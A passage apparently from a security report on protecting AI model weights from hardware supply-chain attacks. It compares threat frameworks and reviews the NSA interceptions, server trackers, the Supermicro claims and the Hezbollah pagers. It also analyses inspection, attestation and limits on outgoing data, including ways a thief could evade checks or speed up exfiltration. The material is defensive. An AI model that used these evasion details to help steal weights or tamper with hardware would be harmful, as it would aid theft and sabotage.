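RAND's researchers name the asset, which helps an operator rule measures in or out. The operator can ask whether a given act would bring someone closer to the weights, and how much protection is needed against a likely attacker. Miller's catalogue can mislead on the first question, because its entry on intercepted hardware omits disclosure. CAPEC rates the skills an attack needs, but it doesn't combine them with staff, time and money to describe a whole operation.

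RAND's two reports cover theft, copying and imitation of weights, and leave out attacks on a model's integrity or availability unless they help a thief. Sabotage of a training run therefore falls outside both reports, and a company worried about sabotage would need to start from CAPEC or Miller's catalogue.

Neither report sets out the steps of an attack. Suppose an agency swaps a server's network card in transit, uses it to capture a password, and then moves the weights out of an isolated network. This theft combines at least three vectors from different categories, but the lists don't show their order or the best place to interrupt them. RAND acknowledges this by describing the vectors as a subset of a broader kill chain. CAPEC describes the swap in more detail.

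The security measures also vary in how specific they are. Someone can check for drill holes or replaced cables and record the result, but a buyer told to practice "security-minded hardware sourcing" must still decide what to ask. The System of Trust has hundreds of questions for that purpose.

The next table matches the vectors to the closest entries in the other frameworks. "Gap" means that there is no close match.

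| Vector | CAPEC pattern | NIST control in SP 800-161 | System of Trust category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct physical access | Physically Hacking Hardware | Access permissions (PE-2) | Physical access to service infrastructure |
| Portable devices | USB Memory Attacks | Partial: building searches (PE-3(2)) | Gap |
| Devices in other locations | Physical Theft | Alternate work site (PE-17) | Partial: susceptibility |
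| Evasion of access controls | Bypassing Electronic Locks and Access Controls | Physical access control (PE-3) | Partial: physical access to service infrastructure |
| Penetration of hardware security | Hardware Fault Injection | Tamper resistance (SR-9) | Tamper tolerance, but without questions |
| Armed break-in | Partial: Bypassing Physical Security | Partial: physical access control (PE-3) | Gap |
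| Military takeover | Gap | Partial: facility location (PE-23) | Partial: external influences |
| Removal of devices (2026) | Physical Theft | Delivery and removal (PE-16) | Gap |
| Shoulder surfing (2026) | Shoulder Surfing | Gap | Gap |
| Services and equipment | Malicious Hardware Component Replacement, among others | Inspection (SR-10), authenticity (SR-11) | Malicious taint, counterfeit |
| Code and infrastructure | Open-Source Library Manipulation | Firmware and software integrity (SI-7) | Malicious taint |
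| Vendors with access | Gap | Supplier assessment (SR-6) | Organisational security |
| Front operations (2026) | Partial: Pretexting | Supplier assessment (SR-6) | External influences |

CAPEC covers the physical acts best, while NIST and the System of Trust are stronger on suppliers. The gaps around armed force are understandable in guidance for buyers, but they matter to an AI company that rents a data centre in an unstable country. All three frameworks cover RAND's vector for services and equipment best, though it is the least specific of the hardware vectors. An operator could therefore use RAND's lists to decide which attackers to prepare for, then turn to the other three for details of equipment tampering.

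### NIST's guidance in AI security standards

AI security work already reuses much of NIST's guidance. RAND links its groups of measures to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to managing security risks. SL3 includes the safeguards in NIST SP 800-171, which apply to contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. SL4 adds controls equivalent to the strictest FedRAMP standard. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues also builds on NIST's controls.

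Brass-Gershovich and colleagues refer repeatedly to eight NIST publications, including SP 800-53 and SP 800-161. They cite SP 800-161 for two measures: at ISL3, a review of outside software, and at ISL4, independent verification that the hardware supply chain is free from interdiction.

The hardware measure specifies the right result but not most of the steps needed to achieve it. Either the hardware vendor or a reputable third party may verify the hardware, and a vendor checking its own supply chain is hardly independent. A vendor also can't vouch for what happens to the equipment after it leaves the vendor's control, unless someone checks it again on arrival. Citing SP 800-161 doesn't settle how to do that check. An AI company writing a contract could take the duty to verify from SP 800-161 and the tests from the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, and require both after the last carrier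 hands over the equipment.

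## Equipment intercepted in transit

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ask AI companies to verify that nobody has intercepted their hardware in transit. Two operations are public in enough detail to show what such a check would have to find. The US National Security Agency (NSA) put implants into network equipment on its way to foreign buyers, and US law-enforcement agencies hid location trackers in shipments of AI servers.

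### The NSA's interceptions

The German magazine Der Spiegel described the practice in December 2013, in an article excerpted by the US news site Common Dreams (2013). When a target ordered a new computer, the NSA's hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations, could divert the delivery to a secret workshop called a "load station". Agents there carefully opened the package and loaded malware or installed extra hardware.

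The agency's own account appeared five months later, when the journalist Glenn Greenwald published the NSA's *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010). The ACLU (2014), a civil-liberties group that keeps a copy, identifies it as a post from SIDtoday, an internal newsletter. The unnamed author, a manager in the hacking unit, described an interdiction in this order:

1. The NSA intercepts a shipment of servers, routers or similar devices on its way to a target.
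2. It redirects the shipment to a secret location.
3. Staff there install a beacon in the device. A beacon is an implant that contacts its owner once it is running.
4. They repackage the device and put it back into transit to the original address.
5. After the buyer has installed the device, the beacon calls a computer that the NSA secretly controls.

In one recent case, the call came after several months and let the NSA exploit the device further and survey the network around it. The manager ranked these interdictions among the unit's most productive operations because they placed access points inside networks that were hard to enter any other way. The article doesn't state how many devices were involved or how often the operations failed, and a manager writing for colleagues has some reason to promote the unit's work. But the manager did not expect outsiders to read the article, so it is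 better evidence than most public material on hardware tampering.

Other leaked documents help explain how the NSA found the right shipments and what it installed in them. An NSA brief from April 2013 concerns equipment for a classified telephone network. Analysts discovered detailed plans for the network, then identified and tracked the equipment order. A joint team from the NSA and a partner agency intercepted the shipment overseas. An older catalogue of the NSA's tools includes DEITYBOUNCE, malware for the BIOS of four models of Dell server. Operators could install it remotely or by intercepting the server in transit, and it ran while the operating system was loading.

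The work also needed a large organisation. According to The Intercept's *Core Secrets* (2014), the NSA and the US Army shared authority over TAREX, a programme that supported supply-chain operations and hardware implants. TAREX staff worked within CIA, FBI and Defense Intelligence Agency operations. An AI company facing a comparable state should expect those intercepting its equipment to have help from colleagues with access to its email.

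A photograph in the newsletter showed agents opening a Cisco box. Cisco said it did not work with any government to weaken its products. In May 2014 its chief executive, John Chambers, wrote to President Obama to ask for rules restraining such surveillance, arguing that customers had to be able to trust what Cisco delivered. In 2015 the company's security chief, John Stewart, said Cisco had begun shipping some equipment to addresses unconnected with the customer. Miller and NIST recommend the same kind of concealment. Such concealment would hinder an agency that searches shipping records for a customer's name, but not one that has read the customer's plans and knows about the false address.

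### Trackers in AI servers

The second case involves equipment that AI companies buy. Reuters' *Uncle Sam is Watching* (August 2025) reported that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in selected shipments of advanced chips. They wanted to catch, and gather evidence against, people smuggling the chips to countries under US export restrictions, chiefly China. Two people with direct knowledge said the authorities tracked only shipments under investigation. Five people in the server supply chain also said they knew of trackers in shipments from Dell and Super Micro, which build servers around Nvidia and AMD chips.

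The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, is typically involved in placing trackers in shipments. The FBI and Homeland Security Investigations sometimes take part. Agents may need only administrative approval to install a tracker, although a judge's warrant makes the data easier to use in court. The method dates back to at least 1985, when the US Customs Service, acting on a search warrant, intercepted a crate from Hughes Aircraft at a Houston airport and put a tracker in it.

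Most of the trackers were in the packaging. A 2024 shipment of Dell servers, however, had large trackers on the boxes, smaller ones hidden in the packaging and others inside the servers. Some of the larger ones were about the size of a smartphone.

Reuters' sources did not know who had installed the trackers or where on the route. The authorities sometimes get a company's consent for a tracker, so some of these servers may have left the factory with one already inside. That would not strictly be interdiction, because nobody would have stopped the shipment, but the buyer would still receive a server containing a device it had not ordered.

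Official responses revealed little. China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter. The month before, the country's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over fears that its chips contained backdoors, which Nvidia denied. Dell said it knew of no government programme to put trackers in its shipments. Super Micro would not discuss its security practices, and AMD did not reply. In another version of the story, Reuters' *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025), Nvidia said it did not install secret tracking devices in its products, which does not rule out installation by others.

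Resellers responded by searching diverted servers for trackers. Two China-based dealers in restricted chips told Reuters that they did this regularly, and another source had seen images and videos of resellers removing trackers. In a US criminal case that month, prosecutors quoted a message telling one defendant to look carefully for a tracker on servers made by Quanta. These smugglers are among the few people known to routinely check AI servers for hidden devices. Their finds show that inspection can detect a device the size of a phone, but nobody knows how many smaller ones they missed.

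### Smuggled servers and the grey market

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first public admission of something he had long denied. Huang also said that Nvidia had put Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, on a "no-sell" list in June 2025. By then, Nvidia had learned that the US was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that Megaspeed did not want Nvidia to look into some of the chips in its data centres. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

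Huang said the diversion happens after Nvidia has sold its chips to computer makers and those companies have built them into systems for data centres and cloud providers. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he called identifying the final users a real problem because they are not Nvidia's customers. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company. Senators were sceptical, but his description of the route matches the tracker cases, in which smugglers dealt in complete servers.

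The history of a smuggled server is uncertain because everyone who handles it has a reason to hide the previous owner, the route or the final buyer. The manufacturer's records may show a sale to a company in Malaysia and nothing afterwards. Resellers who search for trackers have to open the packaging and perhaps the server, so a later buyer who finds a broken seal or a scratched screw can't tell whether someone removed a tracker, took out a good part or added an implant.

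This changes who might be able to tamper with the equipment. RAND's specialists thought hardware supply-chain attacks were much harder for amateurs and lone professionals, which is reasonable when an established carrier ships the equipment in a sealed crate. But a reseller already has the server, so it could load altered firmware into a management controller without intercepting anything, or let someone else do so for a fee.

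An AI company can encounter equipment with gaps in its history even if it would never knowingly buy smuggled servers. A broker may offer scarce accelerators for immediate delivery, or a small cloud provider may rent out machines that it bought second-hand. Before signing a contract, the company should ask for the serial numbers and have the manufacturer confirm who first bought the equipment. If the manufacturer can't account for a server since that first sale, the company should treat it as if strangers had opened it.

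### Proposals to verify where chips are

The proposed US Chip Security Act would require a mechanism for exporters to tell whether advanced chips sent abroad have reached the wrong country. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options: facility inspections, signed statements by companies, and signals from the chip. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association said the tracking requirements might be infeasible, but Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him the company could implement them.

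The bill was close to passing in early December 2026 but was not yet law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, had agreed on 3 December to attach it to the annual defence bill. The version that a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) objects that this is too slow, and that "periodic" inspections would let an owner move chips before the inspectors arrived.

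Without waiting for the law, Nvidia said on 30 November that it would require specialist AI cloud providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips. The tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre processors.

Location checks would do little against the NSA's method of intercepting a server in transit, adding something to it and sending it on to the buyer. They are designed to find equipment that never arrives at its approved destination. A chip in a crate has no power, so it can't report a detour, and once the buyer switches it on, it is where it should be.

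### Five questions about one crate

Suppose an integrator ships AI servers to a data centre, and a foreign agency opens the crate on the way. The agency installs altered firmware on one server's management controller, replaces a network card in another server, and sends everything on. The table shows what each framework offers the data centre's operator.

| Framework | Does it name the act? | Where in the chain of custody? | What does the attacker need? | Which loss? | What can the buyer check? |
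|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill chain | No | Not covered | Not covered | Theft or damage, in the last stage | Outgoing connections, after installation |
| ATT&CK | Yes: shipment interdiction, under Supply Chain Compromise | Before the buyer receives it | Not covered | Covered under other tactics | Firmware, start-up process, hardware inventory |
| CAPEC | Yes: CAPEC-522 for the card, CAPEC-523 for the firmware | Distribution | Physical access and high skill, for the card | Not stated for the card | Tamper-evident packaging |
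| SP 800-161 | Partly: diversion and substitution (PE-20) | Transport and storage | Left to the user | Left to the user | Delivery (PE-16), inspection (SR-10), firmware (SI-7) |
| System of Trust | Yes: shipments open to interception or diversion | Carrier and warehouse | Not covered | Not covered | Packaging that differs from the maker's |
| RAND's lists | Yes, in the 2026 report | Final assembly to delivery | Staff, time and money | Theft of weights or insights | Firmware audits and dismantling of selected devices |

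The kill chain is least useful before delivery. In the NSA's operation, reconnaissance meant finding the order and weaponization meant building the beacon. The buyer could see neither of these steps, nor the installation. Its first chance to notice anything on its own network came at command and control, which in the newsletter's example happened months later. An operator who watched a new server closely for only its first week would have missed the beacon's signal.

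CAPEC names the two acts more precisely than any other framework. The difference matters because a visual inspection might expose the card but not the firmware. The newsletter does not specify whether its beacons were hardware or firmware, so they could fit either pattern. DEITYBOUNCE clearly belongs under CAPEC-523. The trackers fit only the broader pattern that covers both. CAPEC also implies a more skilled attacker than some of these operations require, since hiding a battery-powered tracker in foam takes no knowledge of server design.

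SP 800-161 and the System of Trust are the most useful of the three models to the operator for addressing where the attack takes place. If the operator follows NIST's control on tracking and puts its own tracker in the crate, the tracker might record a detour to a load station. But agents who open the crate could find the tracker, as the resellers did, and leave it in the warehouse while they take the server elsewhere. The System of Trust's questions about past interceptions would have been of little use to the NSA's targets, but its questions about routes and storage could have helped them choose a carrier.

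RAND best describes the attacker and what could be lost. The documented NSA operations, with their analysts, partner agencies and ready-made implants, are well within the range of capabilities RAND describes for states. The altered controller holds no weights when it arrives, so if the checks on arrival fail, the operator still has later chances to stop a theft.

### Checks on arrival

The frameworks suggest several checks but do not compare what each would miss. The next table does this for the four most obvious ones.

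| Check | What the buyer does | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seals | Compares numbered seals with a list the integrator sent separately | A careless opening, or a seal with the wrong number | A convincing copy, or anything added before sealing |
| Weight | Weighs the crate, each server and selected cards | A heavy tracker, or a missing or different part | Altered firmware, small implants and matched replacements |
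| Imaging | Photographs and X-rays boards and compares them with a genuine unit | Extra chips, wires, batteries and radios | Altered firmware, or changes inside a chip too small to see |
| Attestation | Asks each device for a signed statement of its hardware and firmware | Unapproved firmware, or a copy without the maker's secret key | Parts that the statement does not cover |

Seals are easy to check, but they are weakest against intelligence agencies, the attackers an AI company should fear most. Dark Reading's *NSA Reportedly Adds Backdoors To US-Made Routers* quotes Greenwald's account that the NSA repackaged devices "with a factory seal" before sending them on, so an intact seal is weak evidence of safety. A broken seal is also weak evidence of tampering, because customs officers legitimately open crates. The operator can improve the test by using seals that the server maker does not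 use and never sending the list of seal numbers with the crate. An agency would then have to copy an unfamiliar seal at short notice.

Weighing a whole server is a poor way to detect an added device. An eight-accelerator machine weighs roughly 130 kilograms, and a 200-gram tracker would add only about 0.15 percent, which normal differences in packing and cables could hide. Weighing a single network card is more sensitive, but an attacker with a genuine card to copy can match its weight.

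Imaging would probably have found the trackers in the Dell servers. It might also find an extra chip on a board, if the inspector has a reliable reference to compare the board with. Another server from the same crate is a poor reference because the interceptor may have altered both in the same way. The operator should get reference images directly from the manufacturer, or use a unit that arrived by another route. Thick metal heat sinks can hide parts of a board from X-rays, so inspectors may have to remove them, which takes time and risks damaging expensive equipment.

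Attestation can detect changes that a camera can't see. A modern server that measures its BIOS from a protected chip at start-up could reveal a change like DEITYBOUNCE, provided the buyer compares the measurement with the maker's approved version. The buyer also has to find out which parts the check covers. A valid attestation from the accelerator is no evidence about the network card beside it, and a tracker with its own battery isn't measured at all. Researchers have also found ways to defeat attestation on running servers by attaching cheap equipment to the memory.

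The agency in the example changed one controller's firmware and replaced one network card. Attestation or a firmware comparison could detect the firmware change if the check covers that controller. The replaced card might fail attestation or look wrong under X-ray, but a genuine card with a tiny added component might pass both checks. An operator therefore needs at least one check of the firmware and one of the physical parts.

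Few operators can do all this for every server. If someone has altered one server in a delivery of 1,000, inspecting 50 at random gives a 5 percent chance of finding it. If ten were altered, the chance of finding at least one is only about 40 percent. Random selection is more useful for deciding which servers hold the model weights. The operator could choose 50 servers at random after the delivery arrives, inspect each one thoroughly, and keep its most valuable model only on those. If an interceptor had altered one server, there would be a 1 in 20 chance that the operator chose it, and it would still have to pass inspection. The other 950 need to be on a separate network, because an implant in any of them could otherwise attack the chosen 50.

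## Equipment altered before delivery

A buyer who suspects that someone tampered with equipment in transit can compare it with a clean unit from the same factory. That comparison may be useless if the tampering happened during manufacture, because every unit could have the same alteration. The best-known allegation of such tampering in servers has not been publicly proved, but there are confirmed cases in other equipment, the best known being the pagers that exploded in Lebanon in 2024.

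### The Supermicro reports

*The Big Hack* (Robertson and Riley, Bloomberg Businessweek, October 2018) reported that operatives from a Chinese army unit had added tiny chips to server motherboards from the Californian company Supermicro during manufacture. One official told the reporters that the chips had reached almost 30 companies, including a major bank. Three senior insiders at Apple said the company had found such chips in the summer of 2015. The article also claimed that Amazon knew of chips in servers made by Elemental, a company Amazon was buying.

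The supposed target was the management controller. CyberScoop's *DHS, Apple push back on Bloomberg supply chain story* quotes Nicholas Weaver, a computer-security researcher, who thought the attack plausible because an added chip could feed the controller altered code. His view that the attack could work is not evidence that anyone carried it out.

The companies' denials were unusually specific. Apple (2018) said it had never found malicious chips in any server, had never contacted the FBI about such an incident and was not under a gag order. It suggested that the reporters had confused the story with a 2016 incident in which it found an infected driver on one Supermicro server. AWS's *Setting the Record Straight on Bloomberg BusinessWeek’s Erroneous Article* said that Amazon had never found modified hardware in its data centres, and that the outside security review it commissioned before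 buying Elemental had found no altered chips.

The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre both said they had no reason to doubt the companies. Engadget (2018) reported that Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, had seen no evidence of tampering but told CyberScoop that his staff were "always watching". In *NSA Cyber Official Asks for First-Hand Accounts of Chip Hacking*, Voskuhl quotes the NSA's Rob Joyce as "befuddled". Joyce could not corroborate the story and asked anyone with first-hand knowledge to come forward.

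That December, Supermicro (2018) told customers that an outside firm had tested a sample of its boards and found nothing malicious. The sample included the type of board shown in the article and boards bought by companies the article named. The result is evidence against widespread alteration, but much weaker evidence against selective alteration, because a sample can easily miss the altered boards.

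Bloomberg did not retract the story. In February 2021, *The Long Hack* (Robertson and Riley, 2021) used interviews with more than 50 people to present the events in the story as part of a longer series of attacks. The three main claims have different amounts of support.

| Reported incident | Who supported it | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| 2010: hidden start-up code in thousands of Pentagon servers sent data to China | Six former senior officials, unnamed | The NSA could not confirm that it had happened |
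| 2014: Chinese hackers entered Intel's network through a firmware update from Supermicro's website | Two people who saw Intel's presentation about it | Intel confirmed a problem on two systems and said it lost no data |
| 2015: the FBI warned companies about extra chips on Supermicro boards | Executives and former officials, some named, who had heard about the chips | Supermicro said nobody had ever told it of such a discovery |

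The 2014 incident is the most credible because Intel confirmed it, but it involved a software update, not altered hardware. The evidence for extra chips is second-hand. Mukul Kumar, a former security chief at the chip designer Altera, described an FBI briefing, but Altera did not use Supermicro servers. Mike Janke, an investor, said that two companies he advised had examined tampered boards for the government, but neither company has spoken publicly.

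Supermicro (2021) called the new article "a mishmash of disparate and inaccurate allegations" and repeated that it had never found a malicious chip. In *Bloomberg’s ‘big hack’ sequel only raises more questions*, Hackett (2021) asked why no chip had appeared in public. In May 2023, Daring Fireball's *The Talk Show* (2023) noted that none had appeared after five years, and none has since.

Secrecy could explain some of this silence. Former officials told Robertson and Riley that the technical details were classified, and several executives who had been warned said they were given too little information to find a chip. But secrecy does not explain why Apple and Amazon issued detailed denials when they could have declined to comment. The added chips are best treated as a plausible but unproven attack, and a company should not cite them as a precedent when setting its inspection budget.

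Supermicro's more recent troubles concern the alleged smuggling of servers to China, not tampering with them, as reported in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026).

### The pagers sold to Hezbollah

On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group and political party, exploded within moments of each other. Walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The two attacks killed 39 people and wounded more than 3,400, according to a Reuters investigation that The Times of Israel published as *How Hezbollah was fooled into purchasing explosive pagers*. Israel did not officially claim the operation at first. Saida Online's *Two Years After the Explosions* (2026) reported from Lebanon that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu posted a video in September 2026 with an Arabic caption declaring Israel responsible.

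Superville (2024), in *Former agents explain how Israel got its exploding pager plan to work*, summarises television interviews with two retired Israeli agents. They said Israel began selling Hezbollah walkie-talkies with hidden explosives about ten years earlier and left them dormant. In 2022 Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, learned that Hezbollah was buying pagers from Gold Apollo, a Taiwanese company. Mossad then used shell companies, including one in Hungary, to partner with Gold Apollo, which did not know it was dealing with Mossad.

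Gold Apollo's chairman said a former employee and her boss had approached him about three years before the attack. He licensed them to design their own products and sell them under his brand. Their pager, the AR-924, was bulky and did not impress him, but he put it on his company's website.

Nobody else sold the AR-924 or its battery, so the agents also had to invent a history for both products. A website with a Hong Kong address advertised the pager, two online shops listed the battery, and people on battery forums discussed it as if they had used it. The company named on the website did not appear in Hong Kong's records. A salesperson then kept lowering the price until Hezbollah's buyer accepted.

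The explosive in Hezbollah's pagers was inside the battery pack, and neither it nor the detonator showed up on an X-ray. When the pagers arrived in February 2024, Hezbollah put them through airport security scanners, which raised no alarm. Schneier's *More Details on Israel Sabotaging Hezbollah Pagers and Walkie-Talkies* quotes a press account in which Israeli officials said they believed Hezbollah had also taken some apart. The same officials said Mossad had overseen the pagers' assembly in Israel, although Reuters could not establish where they were made.

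Hezbollah noticed that the batteries ran down too quickly, which was probably its best chance to discover the plot, but it was still handing out pagers hours before the attack. Battery specialists told Reuters that the 35-gram pack held only a fraction of the energy it should for its weight. Hezbollah could have found that something was wrong by comparing the pack's capacity with that of an ordinary battery of the same weight, but not by comparing AR-924s with each other, since they were all altered in the same way.

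An AI company can apply the same idea. If a network card draws more power than its listed parts should need, or a server's memory is slower than specified, the cause may be an ordinary fault, but the company should find out before loading model weights onto the machine. The test would not catch an implant that uses almost no power.

### Malicious circuits inside chips

A change inside a chip is harder to find than an extra chip on a board, because nothing on the board looks out of place. Researchers call such a change a hardware Trojan. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) showed that an attacker could weaken a chip's random-number generator without adding any transistors or wires. The generator still passed its built-in self-test, but someone who knew about the change could guess the encryption keys it produced.

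External measurements of a chip, such as its power use, reveal only fairly large additions. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) put the smallest detectable Trojan at three to four orders of magnitude smaller than the original design. On an accelerator with 100 billion transistors, that would be at least ten million transistors, while a malicious function can need fewer than ten. Methods have improved since 2015, but detecting an addition that small would require about a millionfold improvement on the 2015 limit.

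Taking a chip apart works much better. Inspectors remove its layers one at a time, photograph each with an electron microscope and compare the images with the design. Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* on four chips with feature sizes from 90 down to 28 nanometres. One team made 40 small changes to the design files, to stand in for Trojans, and the other looked for differences between the files and the finished chips. The second team found 37 of the changes and missed three, all on the 28-nanometre chip, the most advanced.

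The tests also produced about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million standard cells, the ready-made blocks from which designers assemble a chip. That was few enough for experts to check by hand, but at the same rate, a chip with a billion cells would produce more than 300,000 false alarms. Leading accelerators are much larger than the test chips and have finer features, so the success rate of over 90 percent probably would not hold for them.

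*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) examines how suitable standard cells are for Trojans. This matters for inspection because comparing images depends on telling one cell from another.

This kind of inspection destroys the chip, so an AI company can use it to gain confidence in other chips from the same production run, but not to check the one that will hold the weights. The inspectors also need the original design file, which a chip designer would be reluctant to hand over. The designer is therefore better placed than the buyer to do the inspection, and a large buyer could ask for the results in its contract. Inspection would still miss a change that an insider had already made to the design file, because the finished chip would match the file.

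Some engineers conclude that buyers should assume their hardware is already compromised. *Zero Trust for Hardware Supply Chains* (2021), from the US defence-industry association NDIA, recommends giving each component as little access as possible and monitoring it throughout its life, but says the approach is unproven for hardware and its costs are unknown. The approach does return attention to the network, where the kill chain is most useful.

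### The kill chain's best case

Supporters of the kill chain can accept everything above and still argue that the kill chain is enough. An implant hidden in a server to steal data must eventually send the data out, however well it was hidden and at whichever factory. A defender who watches outgoing traffic can catch it then, without a list of factories, couriers or types of chip.

The Supermicro reports, if accurate, support this argument. According to Robertson and Riley, a Pentagon security team noticed servers behaving unusually in 2010 and found altered start-up code that was periodically sending out data about the network. Kumar said the FBI had described the extra chip as "calling home" to China. Apple used the same reasoning in its defence, telling Congress that it had found no sign of the outgoing traffic such a chip would cause. Officials reportedly let the Pentagon implant run from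 2013, with countermeasures in place, to learn about the people behind it. Hutchins and colleagues recommended this kind of learning from an intruder.

Weights are especially awkward to steal this way because the files are so large. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, which would take about 93 days to send at one megabit a second and about 250 years at one kilobit a second.

| What the implant sends | At 1 gigabit a second | At 1 megabit a second | At 1 kilobit a second |
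|---|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte of weights | 2.2 hours | 93 days | 250 years |
| 10 megabytes of code and research notes | Under a second | 80 seconds | 22 hours |
| A 256-bit encryption key | Under a second | Under a second | Under a second |

A thief could shorten these times. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the file to a quarter of its size and the time from 93 days to 23, usually with some loss of quality. Using a thousand implants, each sending one kilobit a second, cuts the time from 250 years to 93 days. A defender therefore has to limit the total data leaving the site, because a limit on each server would still allow this slow, coordinated theft.

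### Limits on outgoing data

At least two leading developers have adopted controls of this kind. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had begun limiting the rate at which data can leave the computing environments that hold its weights. It called the controls preliminary and did not publish the rate. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI blocked connections to the internet unless staff had explicitly approved them. This restricts destinations but not volume, so a thief using an approved connection could still send a large file unless another control stopped it. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues goes further by requiring hardware to enforce the limit, so that an intruder who controls the software cannot raise it.

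A low limit on outgoing data is easiest to impose on a site that only trains models, because a site that answers users has to send text out all day. Suppose a site serves 10,000 people at once and sends each of them 200 bytes a second. That is 16 megabits a second, enough to carry a terabyte in about six days. Users would notice if a thief replaced all the answers with stolen data. A thief who hid data in 1 percent of the traffic would need about 19 months to send a terabyte, and by then the developer would probably have released a better model.

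So the argument for the kill chain is good when the threat is bulk theft over the network. A strict limit gives defenders months to notice an implant that got past every earlier check, and it works even if they never learn how the implant arrived.

### Sabotage and stolen keys

The argument fails when the attacker doesn't need to send much data. Hezbollah had the pagers for seven months, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that any transmission from them revealed the tampering. An incoming message set them off, and receiving messages was their normal function. A defender watching for outgoing connections would have seen nothing before the explosion, which corresponds to the last stage of the kill chain, actions on objectives.

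A saboteur might not even need to send AI hardware a message, because a hidden circuit can start corrupting calculations on a set date. The owner might see only disappointing results from a training run, and would have to rule out many innocent explanations first. Limiting outgoing data would not stop the sabotage, but rerunning part of the calculation on another maker's chips could expose it, at considerable expense.

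An encryption key of 256 bits is so small that no practical limit on outbound data could block it without also blocking ordinary traffic. A thief who has the key can decrypt a copy of the weights obtained another way, such as from a stolen backup drive. With the kind of Trojan that Becker and colleagues built, the attacker can guess the key, so it doesn't have to leave the building.

Frequent key changes reduce the damage from a stolen key, but they do not protect encrypted files the thief has already copied. A company can do more by keeping the key inside a protected chip that never releases it and by guarding the encrypted copies as carefully as the originals. Neither measure appears on a network monitor, and both depend on the chip being genuine, so they remain vulnerable to tampering in the supply chain.

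### Five questions about the two cases

The first table applies the five questions to the Supermicro claim, assuming someone did add a chip to a board at the factory. The claim is a fair test of the frameworks even if it is false.

| Framework | Does it name the act? | Where in the chain of custody? | What does the attacker need? | Which loss? | What can the buyer check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
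| Kill chain | No | Not covered | Not covered | Theft or damage, in the last stage | Outgoing connections |
| ATT&CK | Yes: compromised hardware supply chain | Before the buyer receives it | Not covered | Covered under other tactics | Firmware, start-up process, hardware inventory |
| CAPEC | Yes: counterfeit part inserted during assembly | Development and production | Access to the assembly process or its parts | Not stated | Little that is specific |
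| SP 800-161 | Only as tampering in general | Supplier records (SR-4) | Left to the user | Left to the user | Inspection (SR-10), firmware (SI-7) |
| System of Trust | Yes: malicious taint in manufacturing | The manufacturer | Not covered | Not covered | Who may use the assembly equipment |
| RAND's lists | Yes, in the 2026 report | Final assembly to delivery | Staff, time and money | Theft of weights or insights | Dismantling of selected devices |

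CAPEC is the most precise about where the tampering happened. *CAPEC-438*, the meta pattern for changes during manufacture, has separate standard patterns for altering a product's design and altering it during development. The distinction matters to a defender because it affects whom to suspect. In the Pentagon story, investigators reportedly found the same code in servers from different factories, which led them to suspect the people who wrote the start-up code rather than those who assembled the boards.

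Supermicro would probably have passed an assessment based on the System of Trust's questions. The company told customers in 2018 that its own employees worked at its contractors' sites, that it tested every layer of every board, and that no single person had unrestricted access to a complete design. Those are good answers, and the practices they describe may well be why nobody has produced a tampered board. But Mike Quinn, a security executive who said US Air Force officials had briefed him, told Robertson and Riley that the attackers knew the design well enough for the altered board to pass its tests. A buyer who accepts that possibility needs to inspect the boards itself, comparing them with reference images from the designer rather than the factory.

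The pagers give quite different results.

| Framework | Does it name the act? | Where in the chain of custody? | What does the attacker need? | Which loss? | What can the buyer check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill chain | No | Not covered | Not covered | Destruction, in the last stage | Nothing before the explosion |
| ATT&CK | Partly: sale of modified products | Before the buyer receives it | Not covered | Covered under other tactics | Nothing that fits a pager |
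| CAPEC | Partly: modification during manufacture, pretexting | Manufacture | Not stated for the modification | Not stated for the modification | Nothing for the modification |
| SP 800-161 | No | Supplier and provenance records (SR-6, SR-4) | Left to the user | Left to the user | Who owns the seller and who made the parts |
| System of Trust | Partly: hidden owners, new sellers | The seller | Not covered | Not covered | Owners, age of the company, product history |
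| RAND's lists | Yes: front operations, in the 2026 report | The seller | Staff, time and money | Not covered, because nobody stole anything | Review of the supplier |

In the pager case, the questions about suppliers are the most useful, because the seller was the attacker. NIST's rule on authorised sellers would probably have stopped the counterfeit Cisco scheme, but it might have failed here. Gold Apollo had licensed its brand and showed the AR-924 pager on its own website, so a buyer who asked whether the pager was genuine could have been told that it was.

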